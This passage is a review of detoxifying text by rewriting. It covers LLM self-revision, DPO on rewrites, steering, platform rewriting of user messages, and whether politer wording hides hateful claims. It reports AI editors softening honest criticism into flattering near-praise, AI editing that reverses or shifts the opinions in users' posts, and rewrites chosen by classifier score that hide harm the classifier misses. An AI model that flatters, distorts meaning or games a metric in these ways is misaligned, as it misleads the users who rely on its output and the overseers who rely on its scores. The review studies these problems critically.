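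Verma and colleagues tested a system they had developed themselves, and few of the failures involved toxicity. Of all the answers they checked, only 0.9% failed on safety and 3.3% on fairness, so the results are better evidence about rewriting in general than about detoxification. They also differ from the results of Ji and colleagues, whose editor usually made answers more helpful. This may be because Ji and colleagues trained their editor to copy what was already good, while Verma and colleagues instructed theirs to satisfy all eight criteria.

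### When the rewrite fails

Some answers still fail after every attempt to rewrite them. In the test by Verma and colleagues, 13 of the 426 answers still failed after the separate editor rewrote them, and 169 failed after the original models revised them. Revision made 21 of those 169 answers worse.

A system should keep the score of every version and avoid replacing a draft with a worse one. It also needs a rule for when the rewriting attempts run out. The procedure in *CRITIC* returns the last version even if it is still toxic, which is acceptable in an experiment but not in a chatbot. The safest rule is to block the answer and tell the user. If the editor refuses to process a toxic draft, the system can try another editor before blocking the answer.

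### Training on the rewrites

Rewriting a model's output doesn't change the model. The same question can produce the same insult again, and anyone who runs the model without the rewriting step will see it. To change the model, the developer has to train it on the rewrites.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave a language model prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, had it criticise each answer according to a written principle, and then had it revise the answer. They collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, choosing the principle for each revision at random from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would remain useful.

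The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Further revisions raised the harmlessness score but lowered the helpfulness score. The criticism step improved small models' revisions but made little difference for large models, and the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. After fine-tuning the model, Bai and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a model's judgments of which of two answers was less harmful.

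*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* describes a way for language models to detoxify their own output without human labels or a second model. Each model first lists words that often appear in its own toxic output, such as "lazy" and "stupid". As the model generates text, a program checks each new word against the list. If the word is on the list, the model judges whether the text so far is toxic, rewrites it if necessary, and continues from the new version. The program saves each toxic text and its rewrite as a pair.

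The pairs then serve as training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the rewrite more probable relative to the original. For a prompt x, a rewrite y⁺ and a toxic original y⁻, training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy made before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls as the model makes the rewrite more probable, and the toxic text less probable, relative to the copy.

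Four models trained on pairs from 20,000 ToxiGen prompts. On 4,000 other prompts, Perspective rated these shares of their outputs toxic:

| Model | Before training | Trained on ParaDetox | Trained on its own rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 13.7% |

The prompts are a severe test because many are hateful statements for the model to continue. Training on the models' own rewrites worked better than training on ParaDetox, perhaps because the rewrites came from the same kind of prompt as the test. But the trained models still produced far more toxic text than remained after the rewriting step. A developer who needs very low toxicity would have to keep using the editor after training.

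The models can also learn the editor's faults. One example in the rewriting prompt turns "That idea is dumb and won't work" into "That idea might need some refinement to be more effective". The first sentence predicts that the idea will fail, while the second suggests that it nearly works. A user who had asked for an honest opinion of a business plan would be worse off with the second answer. The prompt deliberately encourages this change by telling the model to focus on "growth and potential rather than criticism".

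Ji and colleagues also used their separate editor's corrections as training data. Three rounds of this training made the model both safer and more helpful, whereas three rounds of ordinary preference training improved only helpfulness.

### Refusing, steering or training instead

A developer who wants to keep toxic text from users has four main options:

| Method | Extra delay | What the user may lose | Effect on the model |
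|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or blocking | The time to check the answer | The whole answer | None |
| Rewriting | The time to check the answer, and to generate a new one if it fails | Details and criticism | None |
| Steering | Usually small | Fluency, if the steering is strong | None after it is switched off |
| Training | None | Skills or helpfulness, if training goes badly | Lasting, but incomplete |

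Blocking is faster than rewriting because a detector only has to output a verdict, while an editor model has to write a whole answer. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) generates a single token, and its median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds. At 100 tokens per second, a 300-token rewrite would take three seconds, and four rounds would take twelve. Users would also have to wait for the original draft to finish before seeing anything. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time and copies the good ones, which could let a chatbot show each sentence once it is ready.

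Ji and colleagues estimate that training a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO takes 11.25 times the resources needed to train their 7-billion-parameter editor. But each answer the editor processes takes further resources, so a busy service could eventually use more on editing than it would have used on DPO.

To steer a model in *CausalDetox*, Wang and colleagues first identify the attention heads, small components that combine information from different words, that seem most responsible for toxic text. They then change the output z of each of these heads to

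z + α · s · v,

where v is the average difference between the head's outputs for non-toxic and toxic sentences, s is how much its outputs normally vary, and α sets the strength. On ToxiGen prompts, this lowered the average toxicity score of Llama 3 8B from 0.250 to 0.183. Two people who rated 60 outputs from three datasets found a similar fall, from 0.240 to 0.184, although that is a difference of only about seven ratings.

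Stronger steering can make the text much less fluent. On ParaDetox prompts, doubling α with 72 heads cut Llama's toxicity from 0.323 to 0.011, but its fluency fell from 1.28 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 2. Fine-tuning the selected heads improved the ToxiGen score less, to 0.220, but the improvement lasted without steering. Adding steering to the fine-tuned model lowered the score to 0.169.

Few studies compare rewriting directly with the alternatives. Gou and colleagues reprint earlier results for GPT-2, which allow a rough comparison:

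| Method | Type | Openings with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| GeDi | Steering | 21.7% | 43.4 |
| DExperts | Steering | 12.8% | 25.2 |
| Quark | Training | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| Self-Correct | Rewriting by a separate model | 2.6% | 11.8 |

Rewriting removed the most toxicity and barely affected fluency. However, Quark and Self-Correct were both trained using Perspective's scores, and the test also used Perspective to measure toxicity. GPT-2 is also far weaker than any current chatbot.

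A newer study, *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), used GPT-4o to check and, if necessary, rewrite the answers of models that process images and text. The rewrites were safer than the original answers, but the study's own steering method improved safety more and led to fewer refusals. The test used requests whose safety depends on an image, so the result may not apply to rude language.

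Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, tested eight methods on four models. Safety prompts reduced unsafe answers but increased needless refusals, and changing a model's internal calculations often made it less useful. Methods that act on the output made models modestly safer with little loss of usefulness. But most of these methods adjust word probabilities during generation, and only one of the 27 methods that Si and colleagues surveyed rewrites drafts repeatedly. They also found that researchers rarely report how much time or memory their methods use.

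The methods work at different stages, so a developer can combine them. A developer can also start earlier by rewriting the training data, as in *Detoxification for LLM*.

### Rude answers and dangerous ones

Bai and colleagues give an example in which someone asks a model for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app. Nothing in the answer is rude, so a toxicity classifier would probably pass it, and making it more polite would leave the instructions intact.

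After criticising this answer, the model revised it to say that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The revision is safe because it omits the instructions. It is a refusal with an explanation rather than a detoxified version of the original.

The opposite error is to block useful information because of its tone. "Don't mix bleach and ammonia, you moron, the gas can kill you" is toxic, but the warning matters and an editor can easily keep it. A system therefore needs one check for offensive wording and another for dangerous content. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) uses the second kind of check, instructing an LLM judge to "Judge content, not tone" and to look for usable steps, methods or code that would advance a harmful request.

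## What happens when platforms rewrite people's messages?

When a platform edits a message that a person wrote, the new words appear under that person's name, and other people judge the writer by them. This problem doesn't arise when software edits a chatbot's answer, because no person is misquoted.

Platforms can use a rewriting system in three ways. Suppose someone replies to a stranger's post with "your examples are idiotic":

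- The platform can suggest "your examples are bad" before the reply goes out. The writer can accept the suggestion, edit it or send the original.
- The platform can change the reply itself, so that the stranger receives only "your examples are bad".
- The platform can publish the original but show the stranger a softer version, perhaps because the stranger has switched on a setting. Other readers still see the insult.

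The three cases differ in whether the writer, the platform or the reader has the final say over the wording, but they can all use the same software. For example, DID, which Ke and colleagues tested on comments from Xiaohongshu, would work in all three.

### Roblox's rephrased chat

In March 2026, the gaming platform Roblox began rewriting chat messages as players send them. Previously, its filters replaced banned language with hash signs. According to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), "Hurry tf up!" might now arrive as "Hurry up!" At launch, the system rephrased only profanity and worked only in in-game chat, which Roblox limits to age-checked players in similar age groups and their trusted contacts.

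Everyone in the chat sees a notice that the platform has rephrased the message. The original still counts as a violation, so a player who keeps swearing faces the usual penalties.

The main argument for the system is that recipients can still understand the message. Roblox gives the example of a player who swears while warning a friend about a monster. Under the old filter, the friend saw only hash signs. The rephrased message keeps the warning and shows both players what wording the rules allow.

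The main argument against rewriting messages is that players don't choose the words that appear under their names. This hardly matters for "Hurry up!", where the system only drops an abbreviation. It would matter much more for an error like CondBERT's, which turned "idiotic" into "very interesting". Unlike a row of hash signs, a bad rewrite can misquote a player. Other players see a notice that the wording has changed, but they can't compare the new wording with the original.

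Roblox does not describe a step where the sender approves the new wording, although it mentions plans for more user controls. In a fast game, asking for approval might make the warning about the monster arrive too late.

The announcement gives no results for rephrasing. Its figures on players' behaviour come from earlier experiments with warnings and time-outs, which reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties following abuse reports by 6%. Roblox acknowledges that the system "won't always rephrase things perfectly".

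The quality of rephrasing may also vary between languages. Roblox offers rephrasing in every language its automatic translation covers. But in November, Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reported that the platform could detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chats but lacked effective tools for Arabic. Detecting personal information is a different task from rephrasing, but a system can't rephrase swearing it fails to detect.

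### The effect of a pause

A suggested rewrite also interrupts the writer, and the interruption may do some good by itself. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested interrupting writers without suggesting a rewrite. Their six-week experiment included 219,052 Twitter users who had written an offensive reply in English. When people in the test group tried to post such a reply, Twitter asked whether they wanted to review it first. They could then send, edit or delete it. The control group saw no prompt.

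A classifier chose the replies, and human annotators agreed that 95% of a sample were toxic. The following table combines the users' choices with the researchers' reading of 100 edited replies:

| Response to the prompt | Number per 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| Sent the reply unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled it | 9 |
| Edited it to be less offensive | 8 |
| Edited it, but left it equally offensive | 13 |
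| Edited it to be more offensive | 1 |

Over the six weeks, people in the test group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. They didn't send fewer replies overall. The effect was small partly because Twitter prompted people about only some of their offensive replies, roughly two per person.

Most of the fall seems to have come from people cancelling or adequately toning down replies when prompted, which the published totals imply they did about 0.3 times each. They also each wrote about 0.1 fewer replies that qualified for a prompt, which suggests a modest effect on later behaviour. Other users' responses to the prompted tweets were slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9% against 3.1%). But the prompt became less effective with repetition. People cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw it, and a smaller share each time after that.

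A suggested rewrite might have helped some of the people whose edits left the reply just as offensive. Others, such as those who only replaced a few letters with asterisks, probably wanted to keep the insult.

### The effect of suggested words

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested suggested rewordings in conversations about gun regulation. In October 2022, they paired 1,574 people in the United States with someone who disagreed with them. In some pairs, GPT-3 helped one person. At every other turn, the program held back that person's message and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's view, one acknowledged that the view was legitimate, and one was just more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit one or keep the original.

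Writers accepted a suggestion about two thirds of the time. (The paper reports 1,798 acceptances out of 2,742 suggestions, but also says that suggestions replaced 899 messages, exactly half of 1,798. If both totals count everything twice, the rate is still two thirds.)

The partners benefited most. When the writer had received at least one suggestion, partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in the control group did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect political opponents, and about 6 points higher if the writer had received at least four suggestions. The writers didn't rate their conversations more highly, but they became more willing to respect opponents. Neither group changed its views on gun regulation more than the control group did. The researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months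 later.

These results are encouraging, but the study didn't test detoxification. The suggestions appeared regardless of the message's tone, and many added something the writer hadn't expressed, such as "I can see you care a lot about this issue". Argyle and colleagues checked that the rewrites covered the same topics as the originals, but two messages on the same topic, such as background checks, can take opposite sides.

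No group in the experiment had to stop and reconsider without seeing a suggestion, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the rewrite. The program interrupted only the writers, so the larger benefit for their partners suggests that the wording mattered. However, a pause alone might also have led writers to choose kinder words.

A direct test would randomly assign people to three groups. One would post without interruption, another would see a prompt to reconsider, and the third would see the same prompt with a suggested rewrite. The difference between the two prompted groups would be the effect of the suggested rewrite. A fourth group, whose messages the platform changed without asking, would test Roblox's approach, which doesn't pause users to let them reconsider.

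An invitation to reflect doesn't always change behaviour. In a newer trial, *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities and invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot. The experiment involved 893 people and found no significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month, compared with a control group. Unlike Twitter's prompt, which reached people while they could still cancel, these conversations took place after the comments had been posted.

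Platforms that want writers to consider a rewrite will probably have to offer one. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) searched 544,445 English ChatGPT conversations and found only 53 in which someone asked the model to alter an existing social media post. The keyword search may have missed some requests, and people may prefer the editing tools built into a platform.

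### Edits that change the opinion

Those built-in tools can change what a post argues, even when instructed to preserve it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues at the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute, tested nine language models on tweets about contested topics. The models had instructions to improve a tweet, make it more engaging or polish it, and always to keep the user's voice and meaning.

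Five classifiers together scored the opinion in each tweet from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). This table shows how often editing moved a tweet to the other side of the midpoint:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
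| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the more recent model, reversed far fewer opinions, but it still made nearly a fifth of the tweets against feminism appear to support feminism. The main analysis excluded all such reversals, on the reasonable assumption that most users would notice them. The remaining edits still shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics.

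Some of the reversals are obvious to a human reader. A model changed the hashtag on a sarcastic tweet about melting ice from "#climatechangehoax" to "#ClimateAction". Another tweet asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 as president, and the edited version praised "the power of experience".

The percentages are less certain than these examples, because no human checked the scores. The classifiers were right only 82% of the time about which side a human-written tweet on feminism took. They may also score a friendlier tone as support, which would exaggerate the shift when a model polishes a hostile tweet. But when the researchers told a model to hold conservative or liberal views, the measured shifts moved in the expected directions.

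#### How small shifts could spread

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what might happen if many people on a network used the same editor. Each person i starts with an opinion xᵢ(0) and updates it according to

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t)).

Here λᵢ is person i's stubbornness, Wᵢⱼ is person j's influence on person i, and f is the change the editor makes to an opinion. People therefore respond to others' edited opinions, and the editor then alters their posts too.

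In a simple version, the editor pulls every post towards some opinion ν, so that f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν. A smaller m means a stronger pull. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

For example, suppose the average opinion is 0.40, the editor pulls towards 0.60, m is 0.8 and λ is 0.3. One round of editing moves the average by 0.04. The multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, so the long-run shift is about 0.064. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users editing their posts, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-round shift. These are model predictions, and nobody has measured such a change on a real platform.

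#### What this means for detoxification

The study shows that telling a model to keep the meaning isn't enough to preserve it, and detoxification prompts rely on much the same instruction. It doesn't show that detoxification shifts opinions, because the researchers asked for better writing, not less toxicity. Asking a model to make a post more engaging also invites larger changes than asking it to remove an insult, and a system that only turns "Hurry tf up!" into "Hurry up!" has little room to change anyone's opinion.

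Detoxification could also skew a debate even if every individual rewrite is accurate. If people on one side swear more, or a classifier flags them more often, the system will soften more of their posts, and their side will appear less angry than it is.

### Consent and disclosure

This evidence fits well with Dale and colleagues' view that software should only suggest changes to people's posts. A writer can often spot a mistake that a similarity score would miss. *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (2024) describes a system that rephrases replies to make them more receptive. In one example, it changed a writer's claim that Democrats hate America into a reply that began, "I agree that both Democrats and Republicans love this country". The writer would surely reject this as a suggestion, but an automatic system could have posted it.

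Approval doesn't solve the whole problem, though. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without help from a language model. The writers could edit the assisted versions and had to approve them, but the assistance still distorted how 11,091 readers perceived the writers and their opinions. People may approve a text because it reads well, without noticing how it makes them look.

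Telling recipients that a message was edited would help them interpret it, and Roblox does this. Tsirtsis and colleagues think it unlikely that platforms will have to disclose edits to ordinary posts, because the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of AI-altered text only when someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, the duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

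When a platform softens a message only on the reader's screen, the reader may have asked for the change, but the writer doesn't know about it and so can't consent to it. The writer may also get a reply to words they never used. A button that shows the original message would reduce the confusion.

X's "Explain this post" feature intervenes more mildly, leaving the post intact and having the language model Grok add context. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature with 78 posts about abortion. Only 35% of Grok's statements about pro-choice posts supported the post's position, compared with most of its statements about pro-life posts. The researchers traced this difference to one line in X's instructions, which encouraged Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant. A platform that softened posts for its readers could introduce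 a similar bias through its own instructions, and readers would have no reason to suspect it unless they compared the posts with the originals.

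## Does rewriting remove harm or hide it?

A reader who sees only the softened version of a post may think the writer is more reasonable than the original suggests. The system may then have hidden something harmful without removing it.

If a message is harmful because of what it claims, a faithful paraphrase will still be harmful because it makes the same claim. Removing the claim may make the message harmless, but the result is no longer a paraphrase. This objection applies only to the extent that the harm comes from the claim.

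### Three messages

| Message | Rewrite that keeps the claim | Rewrite that drops the claim | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "right f\*cking now" | "right now" | – | No |
| "your examples are idiotic" | "your examples are bad" | "thank you for your examples" | No, unless the insult is the message |
| "those f\*cking parasites on welfare should not be allowed to vote" | "people on welfare should not be allowed to vote" | "I have some concerns about welfare" | Yes |

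The first message contains profanity without a target. The 2025 system of Lai-Lopez and colleagues rewrote it correctly, and nothing harmful remained.

The second message contains both an insult and a criticism. The criticism does no harm, so a rewrite can keep it and drop the insult. This is harder when the insult concerns a person's worth. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Kyungwon Park compared two rewrites of "You're a f\*cking waste of space." One removed only the swear word. The other was "You don't seem to be contributing much right now." Of 31 raters, 25 preferred the second rewrite and 4 preferred the first. The second rewrite is kinder because it makes a different claim. Someone who isn't contributing now might do so later.

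The third message is invented, but Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* gives its polite version as an example of intolerant speech. The rewrite turns an abusive call to take away people's votes into a polite one. If the rewrite also dropped the call, it would leave a vague worry that the writer may not have.

Training data can contain similar rewrites. El Attar and colleagues give a German pair in which the original uses a racist slur to say that there isn't a single Black person in sight. The rewrite replaces the slur with a neutral word and keeps the remark. They acknowledge that changing individual words can't remove the toxic meaning of some messages.

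A rewrite can also drop a text's claim but keep its hostility. A prompt in *Text Detoxification* (2025) includes a sentence accusing the Catholic Church of welcoming unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people. The model rewrite is "The church is full of unrighteous people". This replaces a specific, disputable criticism of an institution with a general insult to its members.

The shared tasks reveal little about hateful claims because their test sentences are mainly explicitly toxic. According to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, the 2025 competition excluded sarcasm, coded hate speech and passive aggression. A high score there mainly shows that a system can handle messages like the first two in the table.

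### Incivility and intolerance

Researchers who study political discussion have long separated rude wording from hostile content. Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, distinguished impoliteness, such as name-calling and vulgarity, from incivility, which threatens democracy, stereotypes social groups or denies people their rights. Rossini makes a similar distinction but calls rude wording "incivility" and hostile content "intolerance".

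Rossini defines incivility by features, such as vulgar words, that someone could remove from a comment without changing its substance. Removing them is close to the definition of detoxification. Intolerance lies in the substance, so a rewrite that preserves meaning can't remove it.

Rude wording and hostile content often occur separately. Papacharissi coded 268 messages from political newsgroups and found 59 that were impolite and 38 that were uncivil in her sense. In total, 80 messages were impolite, uncivil or both, so 17 must have been both. The other 21 uncivil messages had hostile content but no rude wording.

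Rossini coded 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news stories from 2015, taken from Facebook and news websites. Of these, 37.8% were uncivil and 7.8% were intolerant. Almost half of the intolerant comments (48%) were civil in tone. These percentages allow a rough calculation of what a perfect rewriting system would do if it removed all the incivility and changed nothing else:

| Type of comment | Per 1,000, as written | Per 1,000, after rewriting |
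|---|---|---|
| Civil and tolerant | 585 | 922 |
| Uncivil and tolerant | 337 | 0 |
| Civil and intolerant | 37 | 78 |
| Uncivil and intolerant | 41 | 0 |

Rewriting would fully deal with 337 of the 378 uncivil comments, or 89%. The objection holds for the other 41, which would become polite but stay intolerant, roughly doubling the number of politely intolerant comments. Real systems would do worse, partly because Rossini's uncivil comments include accusations of lying, which are hard to soften without changing the claim. The proportions would also differ on other platforms.

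Rossini argues that incivility does less damage to democracy than intolerance. Uncivil comments were more common where people disagreed or gave reasons for their opinions, so some of them were part of a real argument. If Rossini is right, detoxification works best on incivility, which is the less serious problem.

Ordinary readers seem to make a similar distinction. Kümpel and Unkel, in *Differential perceptions of and reactions to incivil and intolerant user comments*, showed comments with different combinations of statements to 964 German internet users. Participants found a comment more offensive and more harmful to society, and were more inclined to delete it, when it contained stereotypes or violent threats, but not when it contained profanity or attacks on someone's arguments. Removing the profanity from a comment that also contains a stereotype might therefore do little to reduce the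 harm that readers see in it.

### Do people still see harm in the rewrites?

"Hiding" can refer to several effects. One is that a rewrite satisfies a classifier while people still find it harmful.

Park's study offers some evidence about what people notice. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rewrote each of 60 English texts twice. The narrow rewrite changed only the words marked as harmful, while the broad one could change the whole sentence. Thirty-one raters compared the two without knowing which was which. The broad rewrite won for 39 texts and the narrow one for 15, with no clear winner for the other six.

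When raters chose a broad rewrite, it was most often because the narrow one left too much harm (36% of these choices). When they chose a narrow rewrite, it was most often because the broad one had changed too much (42%). For example, they preferred a narrow rewrite of "You're a liar and a fraud" that still questioned the person's honesty over a broad one that suggested there might be a misunderstanding and proposed clarifying the situation.

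So people notice harm that remains after an edit, at least when they can compare two versions. But the study doesn't show that classifiers fail to detect it. On the 30 texts from a hate speech dataset, the Perspective API also rated the narrow rewrites as more toxic on average.

Two language models judged the same pairs less reliably. They agreed with the raters' majority choice about two thirds of the time, but mostly because both usually favoured the broad rewrite. After correcting for chance, their agreement with the raters was close to zero (0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for GPT-4o mini).

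Human labels for hate also depend more on content than on tone. *Beyond Hate* (2026) relabeled hateful and harmless posts that combined images and text, coding them for intolerance and incivility. The original "hateful" labels matched intolerance much better than incivility, and about a tenth of the posts with civil wording had been labeled hateful. This supports the view that people can still recognize hate when it is worded politely, although these posts weren't rewrites.

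### Does polite wording help a hostile claim?

A polite version could be worse than the original if it makes the same claim more acceptable. Rossini cites earlier research in which people found civil comments more persuasive than uncivil ones. But other work in the same review found that incivility attracts attention and helps people remember arguments. A polite version might therefore persuade more of its readers but attract less attention and be harder to remember. Neither result shows what happens when software rewrites a hateful claim.

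*Misreading uncivil and intolerant antiimmigration content in digital spheres* (2025) reports a survey of 4,041 people in Austria, France, Hungary and Sweden, who rated rude anti-immigration posts as more intolerant than openly intolerant ones. If readers use rudeness as a sign of intolerance, removing the rudeness could make an exclusionary message harder to recognise. However, the survey did not compare posts with their rewrites.

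This result seems to conflict with Kümpel and Unkel's finding that participants reacted to stereotypes and threats but not to profanity. But the German study asked about offence, harm and deletion, while the four-country survey asked people how intolerant a post was. The posts also differed. A rude post against immigration may already seem hostile to immigrants, whereas a swear word in an ordinary comment needn't suggest hostility to any group.

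A more direct test would keep the claim the same and change only the tone. *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance* (Rossini, Vaccari and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment, with about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It varies whether intolerant posts about women or LGBT people are civil or uncivil. The conference paper gives no results, but the researchers expect readers to judge the uncivil versions more harshly and to be more likely to report them. If they are right, a rewritten hateful post would attract fewer reports than the original.

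They also expect women and LGBT people to be more affected than other readers, whatever the tone. A polite rewrite might therefore remove less of the harm for members of the targeted group than it seems to for everyone else.

### Lost warnings and lost records

Recipients can learn something about a sender from abusive wording. Suppose someone looking for a room writes that their previous flatmates were "filthy", followed by a slur for immigrants, and a system changes this to "My previous flatmates were untidy." An immigrant who reads the new version doesn't learn that the person who might move in uses slurs for immigrants.

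People also hide their contempt without help, but they have to know that they should, whereas an automatic system hides it even for someone who didn't think it necessary.

The evidence on whether rewriting removes useful warnings is indirect. The four-country survey suggests that people treat rudeness as a sign of intolerance, but Rossini's figures suggest it is a weak one. In Rossini's sample, 10.8% of uncivil comments were intolerant, compared with about 6% of civil ones. Someone who relied on rude wording would miss nearly half of the intolerant comments and wrongly suspect many harmless ones. Abuse can still be a sign of other things, such as a violent temper.

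Rewriting can also hide information from moderators and researchers. A moderator who sees only the polite rewrites can't recognise a pattern of abuse, and a researcher who collects them would conclude that people on the platform are polite.

Deleting toxic comments can already mislead researchers. Rossini expected less intolerance on news websites than on Facebook because the websites removed it more systematically, and the comments matched that expectation. Someone who studied only the websites would have underestimated how much intolerance people had written. Rewriting could mislead researchers further, because a rewritten comment stays in the data and looks genuine.

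### Why a classifier's score rewards hiding

Many systems generate several rewrites and keep the one that a toxicity classifier scores lowest. This favours rewrites that are less harmful, but also rewrites whose harm the classifier misses.

A simple model shows why. Write the classifier's score for a rewrite as

c = h + e,

where h is the actual harm and e is the classifier's error. A low score can come from a low h or from a negative e. If h and e vary independently and follow normal distributions, the average share of any improvement in the score that comes from error is

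Var(e) / (Var(h) + Var(e)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity differs between candidate rewrites.

Candidate rewrites of an insult may differ greatly in harm. For example, "your examples are stupid" is much ruder than "your examples are bad". If Var(h) is 4 and Var(e) is 1, only a fifth of the improvement is illusory. But faithful rewrites of a hateful claim all make the same claim and do roughly the same harm. If Var(h) falls to 0.25 while Var(e) stays at 1, four fifths of the improvement is illusory. These invented numbers illustrate why choosing by score is least reliable for hateful claims, which are the messages the objection applies to.

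Retrying failed rewrites carries a similar risk. Suppose every rewrite of a comment is harmful and the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. DID, the system of Ke and colleagues, has this risk, although it can also filter out a comment after a failed rewrite instead of trying again. Ke and colleagues still warn that some harmful content may remain.

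Training on the toxicity score, like selecting outputs by it, makes low-scoring outputs more probable, whatever the reason for their low scores.

A system can also get a high non-toxicity score by changing the meaning. In the Italian tests by De Ruvo and colleagues, the classifier gave Mistral's rewrites 0.882 for non-toxicity and GPT-4o mini's 0.864, well above the 0.677 for careful human rewrites. But Mistral's rewrites were less similar to the originals than those of any other system. Requiring high similarity makes it harder to raise the score this way, but a system can still produce wording that the classifier misjudges.

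Some evidence of what happens under strong pressure to lower toxicity scores comes from text generation rather than rewriting. When Welbl and colleagues combined several methods of detoxifying a language model, the share of harmless prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic fell from 44% to 1%. Human raters also found less toxicity. But when a detoxified model's output still got a very high toxicity score, people usually considered it harmless. The researchers couldn't tell whether lowering the scores further would reduce the toxicity that people see.

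This is evidence of false alarms, not of missed hate, but it shows that a score can become less informative once developers have used it heavily. Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a different classifier from the one that graded the results. This is a sensible precaution, but it helps less if both classifiers learned from similar comments and therefore miss the same kinds of hostility. Park recommends that evaluations report remaining harm and excessive changes separately, because a single score can hide either problem.

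### Replies to the objection

Defenders of rewriting can reply that it spares the target some abuse. In *AraDetox*, human raters who didn't know that language models had written the rewrites generally found them less offensive than the originals. But the raters were reading other people's messages, so their ratings don't show whether a target feels better after reading a polite statement that people like them shouldn't vote.

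The strength of this reply also depends on what the platform would do without rewriting. If it would publish the original, removing a slur is an improvement even if the hateful claim remains. If it would block the message because of the slur, rewriting lets the claim reach people who would not otherwise have seen it.

Another reply is that rewriting saves useful content that blocking would remove. This is well supported for ordinary rude messages, such as a complaint about a late parcel. The AraDetox annotators found that most rewrites keep the meaning, including the original claims, targets and stances. For a hateful post, however, keeping the target and stance supports the objection.

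A platform could rewrite rude messages and block those whose claims are the problem. Ke and colleagues have tested this kind of sorting with DID, so the objection applies less to DID than to systems that rewrite everything. They argue that nobody can make hate speech or threats harmless by rewording them, and that the same is usually true of harassment. But the sorting has to recognise a hateful claim in the original message. A check that looks only for rude wording can't do this, and if it runs after rewriting, most of that wording is already gone.

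Sorting can also block too much. The prompt in *Text Detoxification* tells the model to remove "politically sensitive material" along with insults and threats. A platform that blocked everything under such a broad definition would suppress political opinions as well as hate.

Platforms can also store the original text and disclose the change. If moderators can see the original, they would still have a record of what the user wrote. Roblox already counts the original when deciding on penalties. Researchers would benefit only if the platform gave them access.

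Telling recipients that a message was rewritten restores part of the warning the original wording gave, but Roblox's announcement includes no test of how recipients interpret its notice. The same notice could follow a harmless "Hurry tf up!" or a violent insult, so it reveals little about the sender. A label such as "insult removed" would be more informative.

Suggested rewrites, which El Attar and colleagues also prefer to automatic corrections, create a different problem, because the recipient of an accepted rewrite sees an ordinary polite message with no notice that it was changed. That may be fair when the writer has reconsidered an insult, but it is less reassuring when the writer has accepted a politer way to say that other people shouldn't vote.
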